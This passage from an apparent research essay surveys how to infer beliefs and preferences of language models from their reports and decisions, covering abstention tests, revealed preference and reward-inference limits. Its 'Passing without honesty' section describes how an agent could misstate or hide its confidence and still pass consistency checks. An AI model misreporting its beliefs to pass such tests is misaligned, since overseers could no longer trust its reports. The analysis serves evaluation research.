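Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, accounted for this noise by treating every answer as an imperfect sign of one underlying degree of belief. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case they asked three questions about probability and 13 that called for a decision. They then inferred a single number for the case from the answers of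 one type and used it to predict the answers of the other.

For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. In the best models, one stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision framed as a probability threshold.

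Smolin and Wilder also checked the independence condition using the inferred belief instead of a stated one. For highly capable models, the average leftover link between decision and truth was below 5% on their scale. However, they inferred the belief from all 16 answers, including the decision they were testing, so it already reflected some of the information in that decision. This makes a low figure easier to get than in the original test.

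Their last experiment shows a drawback of using separate conversations for reports and decisions. Two models reasoned about each case five times and gave five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning. A model may therefore reach different beliefs in the two conversations and be honest in both.

### Inferring the utility function instead

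Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, took the opposite approach and estimated a utility function from the agent's choices. The model gpt-oss-20b moved through a small maze drawn in text, where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's beliefs about its position from its internal activity. They defined the belief-action gap as the value the model lost by taking the step it did instead of the best one, given those beliefs and the estimated utilities.

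The average gap fell from 0.47 before the model reasoned to 0.27 afterwards, although the decoded beliefs became less certain. But after reasoning, the estimated utilities predicted only 45% of the model's moves in new cases, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions, so some of the gap may come from errors in the utilities. More direct evidence comes from three cases in which the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported that the way was blocked.

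### Coherent probabilities are a separate matter

An agent's probabilities can contradict each other and still guide its decisions. Suppose an agent gives a patient a 30% chance of illness and a 50% chance of being a smoker. When asked again, it gives a 50% chance of illness if the patient smokes and 30% if not. These answers imply a 40% chance of illness overall, not 30%, so the agent's probabilities break the law of total probability. The agent could still act on the 30% in every decision and pass both of Yamin and colleagues' tests. Another agent might state coherent probabilities but ignore them all when making decisions.

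Yamin and colleagues also ran this kind of check and found that the language models were usually much less consistent than a prediction program trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the tests of decisions didn't necessarily do well on this check. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that the probabilities strong reasoning models give within one conversation mostly follow the basic rules of probability, but those gathered from different conversations often break them.

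Incoherence still matters to anyone who relies on the numbers. As *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out, a predictor that breaks the law of total probability gives answers that depend on how someone divides up the question. For the patient above, a researcher would get 30% by asking directly but 40% by asking about smokers and non-smokers separately.

### Turning the test on the agent itself

These experiments concern beliefs about patients, games and mazes. To test self-knowledge instead, a researcher can ask the agent how likely it is to succeed at a task if it tries, then let it decide whether to try. If the agent acts on its stated chance of success, then among tasks with the same stated chance, it should be as likely to succeed at the ones it declines, if it tried them, as at the ones it accepts. It should also accept tasks more often as the stated chance rises. An acceptance rate that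 fell would still pass the formal test, but would make sense only if the agent preferred to fail.

The question game shows how this differs from scoring payoffs. The agent with loss aversion, choice noise and overconfidence scored only 0.30, although it could tell all three kinds of question apart. If it reports its beliefs honestly, it gives its answers a 55%, 85% or 100% chance of being right, depending on the kind of question, and it answers 33%, 75% and 88% of the time respectively. It answers more often when the stated chance is higher, and within each kind of question the noise is unrelated to whether the answer would be right, so the agent passes both tests. A researcher with enough data could learn that when the agent states a 55% chance, the actual chance is 30%.

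By contrast, an agent that reported 60% confidence on every question but declined the hardest ones would fail the independence test. It would be right on 75% of the questions it answered but would have been right on only 30% of those it declined, so its decisions would reflect self-knowledge that it did not report.

This comparison requires outcomes for the declined tasks, which researchers often don't have. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where judges learn whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if they release the defendant.

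Suppose an agent states a 50% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, accepts 50 of them and succeeds at 40 of those. If it would also have succeeded at 40 of the tasks it declined, its decisions add no information to its reports, and it is just underconfident. If it would have succeeded at only 10 of them, it knew far more than it stated. The results on the accepted tasks are the same in both cases. Assuming that declined tasks would have gone like accepted ones with the same stated chance doesn't help, because the test is meant to check that assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with judges, who may know things about a case that the records don't show.

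The simplest solution is to have the agent attempt every task in a separate session, as Kumaran and colleagues did before they let models abstain. If GPT-4o was equally accurate in both rounds on the questions it chose to answer, their figures imply it had been right on about 60% of the questions it later declined and 69% of those it later answered. An independence test would make the same comparison at each level of stated confidence.

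Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence and confidence estimated from output probabilities each helped predict abstention when the other was held fixed, so neither measure alone captured everything behind the decision. Whether this breaks the independence condition depends on whether what each measure misses is related to whether the answer is correct.

The rule about utility is also harder to satisfy here. An agent that dislikes long tasks will decline more of them, and long tasks tend to be harder. If its stated chances of success don't fully reflect that difficulty, its decisions will predict the outcome better than its reports do, even if it never considered its ability when it declined. Using tasks of similar length with equal payoffs would reduce the problem.

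### Passing without honesty

Yamin and colleagues treat a pass more as a failure to refute the reported beliefs than as proof that the model holds them. A pass also applies only to the kinds of cases they tested. They acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

An agent can do this without much sophistication. Suppose it believes its chances of success on different tasks are 30%, 60% and 90%, but subtracts 20 points whenever someone asks. Each report still corresponds to exactly one belief, so its decisions add no information beyond its reports. Its acceptance rate also still rises with the stated chance, so it passes both tests. A researcher who trusted the reports would see it accept tasks with a stated 40% chance of success and conclude that it was reckless.

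An agent can also keep what it knows out of both its reports and its decisions. If it reports 60% confidence on every question and answers them all, its decisions are consistent with its reports, so it passes the test even if it knows exactly which questions it will get wrong. Researchers would find out only if another decision gave it a reason to use that knowledge.

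## Can irrational choices be told apart from unusual preferences?

One way to tell irrational choices from unusual preferences is to ask whether any set of preferences could explain the choices. Economists have studied this problem since 1938, when Paul Samuelson showed how to infer shoppers' preferences from what they buy. His approach, known as revealed preference, can show that some choices are irrational without assuming which goods the agent likes best. It helps much less when some set of preferences could explain the choices, because many combinations of preferences, beliefs and habits lead to the same choices.

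### Choices that no utility function fits

Suppose a shopper buys one bundle of goods when another would have cost less. If the shopper prefers more to less, they must like the first bundle better, since the same money would have bought the second bundle and something extra.

In a small example, an agent buys 4 units of one good at a price of 2 and 2 units of another at a price of 1, or (4, 2) for short. When the prices change to 1 and 2, it buys (2, 4), so both times it buys more of the more expensive good. Each purchase costs 10. At the first prices, (2, 4) would have cost 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8, and at the second prices (4, 2) would also have cost 8. The agent has preferred each bundle to the other, so no utility function that rises with the quantity of each good can fit both choices.

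The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out conflicts like this one, including those across a chain of purchases. If the agent chose A when it could afford B, and B when it could afford C, it must not choose C when A would have cost less. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices obeys this axiom if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits them all.

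To apply the theorem, a researcher looks for a utility u and a positive number m for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ − uₜ ≤ mₜ × (cost of s at t's prices − cost of t at t's prices).

mₜ is what an extra unit of money was worth to the agent at purchase t. In the example, the bracket is 8 − 10 = −2 in both directions, so u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2m₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2m₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2(m₁ + m₂), which is impossible if m₁ and m₂ are both positive. If the agent had instead bought (3, 4) and then (4, 3), the other bundle would have cost 11 each time, and the inequalities would have had a solution.

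The theorem depends on the assumption that the agent prefers more to less. An agent indifferent to everything would maximise its utility whatever it bought, so without this assumption no agent could fail the test.

### The efficiency index

Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly a set of choices fails, the critical cost efficiency index. A rejected bundle counts as affordable only if it cost no more than a share e of what the agent spent, and the index is the largest e at which no conflict remains. In the example, the rejected bundle cost 8 out of the 10 the agent spent, so the conflict persists for any e above 0.8. At 0.8 the rejected bundle costs exactly the reduced budget, so neither preference is strict, the conflict disappears, and the index is 0.8.

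In *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2021) questions the common interpretation that an index of 0.8 means the agent wasted up to 20% of its money, and the use of the index to rank people by how rational they are. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) instead treats the index as a measure of how close someone comes to buying each level of satisfaction at the lowest possible cost. The worst conflict alone can also determine the index. An agent with 24 sensible purchases and one that conflicts as in the example gets 0.8, the same as an agent with many conflicts of that size.

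Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that even a perfect index doesn't guarantee consistent choices. Suppose both goods cost 1 and the agent buys (4, 2) for 6, when (2, 4) would also have cost 6. At prices of 1 and 2, it then buys (2, 4) for 10, when (4, 2) would have cost 8. These choices violate the axiom, but the slightest reduction in the first budget removes the conflict, so the index is still 1. Andrews proves that such cases almost never occur if the researcher draws the prices at random.

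### How often a random chooser passes

An agent that chooses at random can pass if the test is weak. In the first example, suppose the agent picks a point at random along each of the two budget lines. The lines cross where it buys 10/3 units of each good. Its choices conflict only if each one falls on the third of its line that lies inside the other budget. The chance of this is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so a random chooser passes 89% of the time. If only the agent's income changed, the lines would never cross, and no agent that spent all its money could fail.

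Researchers usually measure a test's power with a method that Bronars proposed in 1987. They simulate many random choosers, and the power is the share who fail the test. The two-budget test has a power of 11%. A test with many budgets that cross can have a power close to 100%.

The test can have high power against random choice and still miss thoughtless choice. An agent that always spends half its money on each good never fails, because an agent maximising the product of the two quantities would make the same choices.

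### GPT as a shopper

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 100 points to divide between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. The four pairs of goods were two risky assets, payments today and in a month, money for oneself and for a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. The test had a power of 99.9%. GPT's average index was at least 0.997 for every pair, while people's averages on the same tasks ranged from 0.963 to 0.985.

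Then the researchers changed how they presented the choices. In one version they wrote prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", which left the budgets unchanged. In another they listed eleven bundles to choose from.

| Goods | Original | Prices reworded | Eleven options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky assets | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now and later | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Self and stranger | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
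| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

Both changes also made people less consistent, but by less.

The high original scores may not reflect preferences at all. When Chen, Liu and colleagues fitted utility functions to GPT's choices, they got almost the same function for all four pairs of goods, close to √a + √b for quantities a and b. An agent with this utility function divides its points in proportion to how many units each point buys. If a point buys three units of meat or one of tomatoes, it spends three quarters of its points on meat. GPT could have done this by splitting the points in proportion to the two numbers in the prompt, without any view about meat or strangers. Such a rule might also explain why its scores fell when the researchers stated prices as points per unit instead of units per point, since a higher number then meant a more expensive good.

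The axiom is also weaker than expected utility theory, which utility-based measures rely on. It requires only that some utility function fit the choices. In the task with risky assets, where both outcomes were equally likely, people's choices gave the better outcome a weight of 0.618 instead of 0.5. Such choices can obey the axiom while violating expected utility. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) describes a version of the index that measures how far budgets must shrink before the choices fit expected utility. According to Andrews, nobody seemed to have run this stricter kind of revealed-preference test on a language model by August 2026.

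### Consistency on wider tests

Andrews mentions a 2024 benchmark by Raman and colleagues that split rationality into many elements and gave each model a report card. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases and found every bias in at least some of them. In one test, a model acting as a manager decides what percentage of a budget to allocate. In a second version, the model is first asked whether it intends to allocate more than, say, 87%. A model with a stable preference about the budget should give the same answer in both versions, so a researcher can test for the bias without knowing the right answer.

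Some tests of rationality measure preferences as well as mistakes. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined questionnaires and games from several fields and found that larger models scored higher. But its measures include appetite for risk, patience and willingness to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and an agent can be unusual in all of these and still be rational. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) avoided this problem by using the efficiency index, and found that all four models it tested were more consistent than simulated random choosers.

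In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between portfolios that differed in expected return and risk, replying with a single letter and no reasoning. Every model consistently rejected portfolios with both a lower return and a higher risk. The models' preferences rarely formed cycles, with transitivity scores between 0.857 and 1. But when the two portfolios were identical, most models chose almost entirely by position, and nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means no position bias. Adding a third, clearly worse portfolio also changed the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other.

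Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, so the instability shows mainly when two options are almost equally good. This matters for abstention because an agent whose chance of success is near its decision threshold is almost indifferent between answering and abstaining. Whether it answers could then depend on the order in which the options are presented.

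Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, challenge a 2025 study by Mazeika and colleagues, which found that larger models have more coherent values. They took 100 of that study's outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. Models compared each version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times per comparison. A model should never choose a version less often as it becomes more desirable. Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this standard. Yet when models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

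The standard is strict enough that a model with perfectly ordered preferences but some noise in its choices would often fail it. If such a model's chance of choosing an outcome rose steadily from 20% to 80% over the seven versions, with 20 choices per version, luck alone would usually cause at least one dip. But noise is unlikely to explain all of the failures, because Ajayi and colleagues set the randomness of the models' output to zero and found that most sets of 20 choices were nearly unanimous. Allowing GPT-5.4 to reason raised its score from 41.3% to 58.6%. Size mattered less, and the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini did better than GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning.

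### A loss aversion that depends on the reading list

If a model had a stable utility function, a researcher could measure its loss aversion once and use it to correct the model's score for self-knowledge. An experiment in *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, August 2026) suggests that this might not work. Yechiam and Tarabeih offered GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 a series of coin tosses with a possible gain of $6 and a possible loss of between $2 and about $10. Some prompts included, before the offers, the abstract of one of three reviews of loss aversion in people, which reported average coefficients of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07.

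GPT-4o's own coefficient was 1.79 after the first abstract, 1.04 after the third, and 1.09 with no abstract. Qwen's coefficient moved in the same direction but much less, from 1.17 to 1.05. With the full papers instead of the abstracts, GPT-4o's coefficient ranged from 1.52 to 1.08.

In the question game, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, a coefficient of 1.79 gives a decision threshold of 0.64, and a coefficient of 1.04 gives a threshold of 0.51. An agent that knew its chances exactly would get medium questions right 60% of the time. It would decline them after reading the first abstract and score 0.5, but answer them after reading the third and score 1, even though its self-knowledge was the same.

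Part of the effect may come from the models following instructions. The prompts with abstracts told the models to answer using "only" the information provided, and a model could reasonably take that as a request to choose as the people in the paper did. This objection is weaker for another experiment, in which the prompt just described how people had chosen in an invented study. The models still followed the people's choices, and changing the number of participants from 43 to 10,583 made almost no difference.

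Other evidence also suggests that preferences depend on the prompt. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), changing the scenario shifted some of the 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term rewards by more than 20 percentage points but barely affected others. Training can change preferences more permanently. Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were risk averse, though the degree varied nearly fourfold. They then trained a small Llama model towards two chosen levels of risk aversion. The trained models came within 13% of the lower target and about 1% of the higher one.

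A utility function may fit a model's choices well within one prompt and badly across several. Andrews recommends giving a model a fixed role and testing for consistency only within that role. For the same reason, a researcher who wants to adjust a model's self-knowledge score to account for loss aversion should measure the score and the loss aversion with the same prompt.

### Three explanations for one pattern of behaviour

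*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) divides an agent into a reward function, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes the agent's skill, biases and habits. A researcher sees only the behaviour and has to infer both parts from it, which is a problem even when the agent's choices are perfectly consistent.

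The ideal agent in the question game abstains on the hardest questions and answers the rest. This behaviour fits at least three kinds of agent. A rational agent could get a reward of 1 for each of these acts and 0 for anything else, and choose the highest reward. An anti-rational agent could get −1 for each of these acts and 0 for anything else, and choose the lowest reward, so that it dislikes everything it does. An indifferent agent could value nothing and behave this way regardless.

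More observation wouldn't help, because all three explanations still fit even if the researcher knows what the agent would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume. Every possible reward function fits if the planner is strange enough. Someone acting on the agent's behalf could not rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that favoring simplicity doesn't solve the problem, though most people would say that these explanations are contrived and that a researcher should prefer a simpler one. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function.

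Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour can also generate it, so a short addition turns a program for the pair into a program for the behaviour. The program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The programs for the contrived explanations are at most slightly longer than that. As an invented example, suppose the shortest program for the behaviour takes 1,000 bits and converting between a program for the behaviour and one for an explanation takes 20. Every explanation then takes at least 980 bits and the contrived ones take at most 1,020, so they are nearly as simple as any explanation could be.

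The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes and how large they are. If it takes 1,500 bits, and the researcher halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, the researcher assigns each contrived explanation at least 2⁴⁸⁰ times the probability of the true one.

The anti-rational explanation is a problem even if the true one is short. Reversing the signs in both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program, so a researcher who found the true explanation would also have an almost equally simple alternative in which the agent wants the exact opposite.

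### Assumptions and replies

The length of a program depends on the programming language. In a language designed so that "0" stood for the true explanation, that explanation would be the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. But they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

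They also only conjecture that the true explanation is longer than the contrived ones. As evidence, they cite findings that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that individuals change their minds about which choices are rational. A description of someone's biases therefore seems to contain information that isn't in the behaviour. Even if the conjecture were false and the true explanation were as short as the contrived ones, the researcher would still have no reason to prefer it to its opposite.

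Armstrong and Mindermann argue that telling irrational choices apart from unusual preferences requires normative assumptions about what agents tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. People constantly judge one another's motives and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. Afriat's theorem, for example, assumes that more is better, and tests that swap the order of the options assume that nobody cares which option comes first. A model that always picks option A could have a strong preference for the letter A. Few people would take this explanation seriously, but the model's choices don't rule it out.

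The argument concerns only behaviour, so a researcher could also look inside the agent. For example, Kumaran and colleagues' evidence that confidence affects abstention counts against the idea that a model abstains by a fixed rule that ignores its confidence. Looking inside is less useful against the anti-rational explanation, because a mechanism that picks the highest value and one that picks the lowest of the reversed values may be the same mechanism described in two ways.

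The result limits what we can infer about an agent's self-knowledge less than what we can infer about its goals. An agent that abstains on the hardest questions and answers the others must be able to tell them apart, whatever it wants. But to infer how confident it is, we need to know how confident it has to be before it answers, and that threshold depends on what it wants.

### A choice rule that is nearly right

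In practice, researchers assume a choice rule and use it to infer the reward function from behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how wrong the inferred reward function can be if the assumed rule is slightly wrong. It measures the error on a scale from 0, when the true and inferred reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are reversed.

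Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), shows that if an agent follows the logit rule, a researcher who assumes the wrong temperature still infers a reward function that ranks all policies correctly. In the question game, the noisy agent with a temperature of 0.5 answers 31%, 60% and 83% of the three kinds of question. From these rates, a researcher who knew the temperature would infer that answering is worth −0.4, 0.2 and 0.8. A researcher who assumed a temperature of 1 would infer −0.8, 0.4 and 1.6, which have the same signs and order.

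Small errors in the observed behaviour can do much more harm. Under the logit rule, or any other rule that makes behaviour change smoothly with reward, agents with opposite preferences can behave almost identically. At a temperature of 0.5, an agent answers 50.5% of the time if answering is worth 0.01 more than abstaining, and 49.5% of the time if it is worth 0.01 less. A researcher whose estimate of how often the agent answers was wrong by one percentage point could get the preference backwards.

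A tiny mistake about how much the agent discounts the future can also lead to an error of 0.5 or more. Suppose an agent multiplies the value of each later step by 0.90, and every situation s is given an arbitrary number Φ(s). Adding 0.90 × Φ(next situation) − Φ(present situation) to the agent's reward at every step doesn't change its behavior, because over a series of steps the additions cancel, apart from a constant. But if the researcher assumes a rate of 0.91, they don't quite cancel, and 0.01 × Φ is left over for each situation the agent reaches. Where Φ is 1,000, the difference is 10. Two agents whose true rewards differ in this way behave identically, so the researcher infers the same reward function for both and must be badly wrong about at least one of them. A slightly wrong model of how the agent's actions affect the world causes a similar problem.

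These results are about the worst case. Skalse and Abate prove that large errors can't be ruled out, but such errors could still be rare. They also suggest that considering fewer possible reward functions might restore some guarantees. The problem with discounting requires a series of decisions, so it doesn't arise when the agent is offered just one question, which it may decline.

For a single question, an unnoticed habit is a more likely source of error. Suppose training has given the noisy agent a tendency to abstain that lowers its log-odds of answering by 1. It now answers 14%, 35% and 65% of the three kinds of question. A researcher who assumed the plain logit rule would infer that answering is worth −0.9, −0.3 and 0.3, and would mistake the habit for a preference not to answer the medium questions. The agent still values answering them at 0.2.

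### Why did the model abstain?

A language model may decline a question because it dislikes losses, because it underestimates its chance of being right, or because its training taught it to refuse uncertain questions. Changing the penalty for a wrong answer can separate some of these causes. If the agent believes that its chance of being right is b, has a loss-aversion coefficient of λ and faces a penalty of L, it answers when

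b / (1 − b) > λ × L.

The table shows, for each of four agents, the true chance of being right above which it would answer. The underconfident agent halves its odds, so when its true chance is 0.6 (odds of 1.5), it believes its chance is 0.43 (odds of 0.75).

| Agent | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with accurate beliefs | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Loss-averse, coefficient 2 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
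| Underconfident | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Trained to refuse below 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

At a penalty of 1, the last three agents all decline the medium questions and answer the easiest ones, which they get right 90% of the time. Raising the penalty to 9 moves the rational agent's threshold for answering from 0.5 to 0.9. The loss-averse and underconfident agents then stop answering even the easiest questions, while the agent with the trained habit makes the same choices as before.

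Another test is to remove the penalty. The loss-averse and underconfident agents should then answer everything, because doubling a penalty of zero still gives zero. An agent that continues to abstain may have a habit of refusing, or it may dislike being wrong for its own sake. Suppose an agent loses an extra k for each mistake, whatever the penalty. It then answers when b / (1 − b) > λL + k. With λ = 1 and k = 1, its threshold is 0.5 at no penalty, 0.67 at a penalty of 1 and 0.91 at a penalty of 9. This agent behaves the same as the loss-averse one at a penalty of 1, but differently at 0.

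No penalty can separate loss aversion from underconfidence of the kind in the table, because doubling the weight on losses and halving the odds have the same effect on the inequality for every question. To tell them apart, a researcher could offer the agent bets with known chances on the same terms, much as Offerman and colleagues used dice to correct people's reports. An agent that declines a bet with a stated 60% chance of winning is probably loss-averse. If it accepts the bet but declines questions it gets right 60% of the time, it is probably underconfident. This assumes the agent treats a stated chance like its own confidence, but the small models in Moon's experiments hardly used the stated chances.

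The penalty may affect more than the threshold. In Fleming and Dolan's experiment, a larger stake made people's bets less informative about their accuracy on the hardest trials. A researcher could check for this by asking for a probability at each penalty and comparing how well the agent separates right answers from wrong ones.

Yamin, Fernandes and Koch (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, use a similar design for training. Across 20 datasets, they ask a model for the probabilities of the outcomes, then change the payoffs and the wording but not the evidence. They train the model to keep the probabilities it stated and pick the action with the highest expected utility. A model that had learned this well should pass the penalty check. But it might have learned only to apply a formula when a prompt states the payoffs, and most questions people ask a chatbot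 don't state any.

A threshold that stays the same when the penalty changes can also have several explanations. The model may have a habit, it may have misinterpreted the penalty, or its utility may depend on being right and not on the researcher's points. An agent that values a right answer at 1 and a wrong one at −2, whatever the prompt offers, answers whenever its chance of being right is above 0.67. This is rational by its own utility function, but an agent trained to refuse below 0.67 would behave the same way. Training a model to avoid mistakes could produce either agent, and changing the penalty would not distinguish them.
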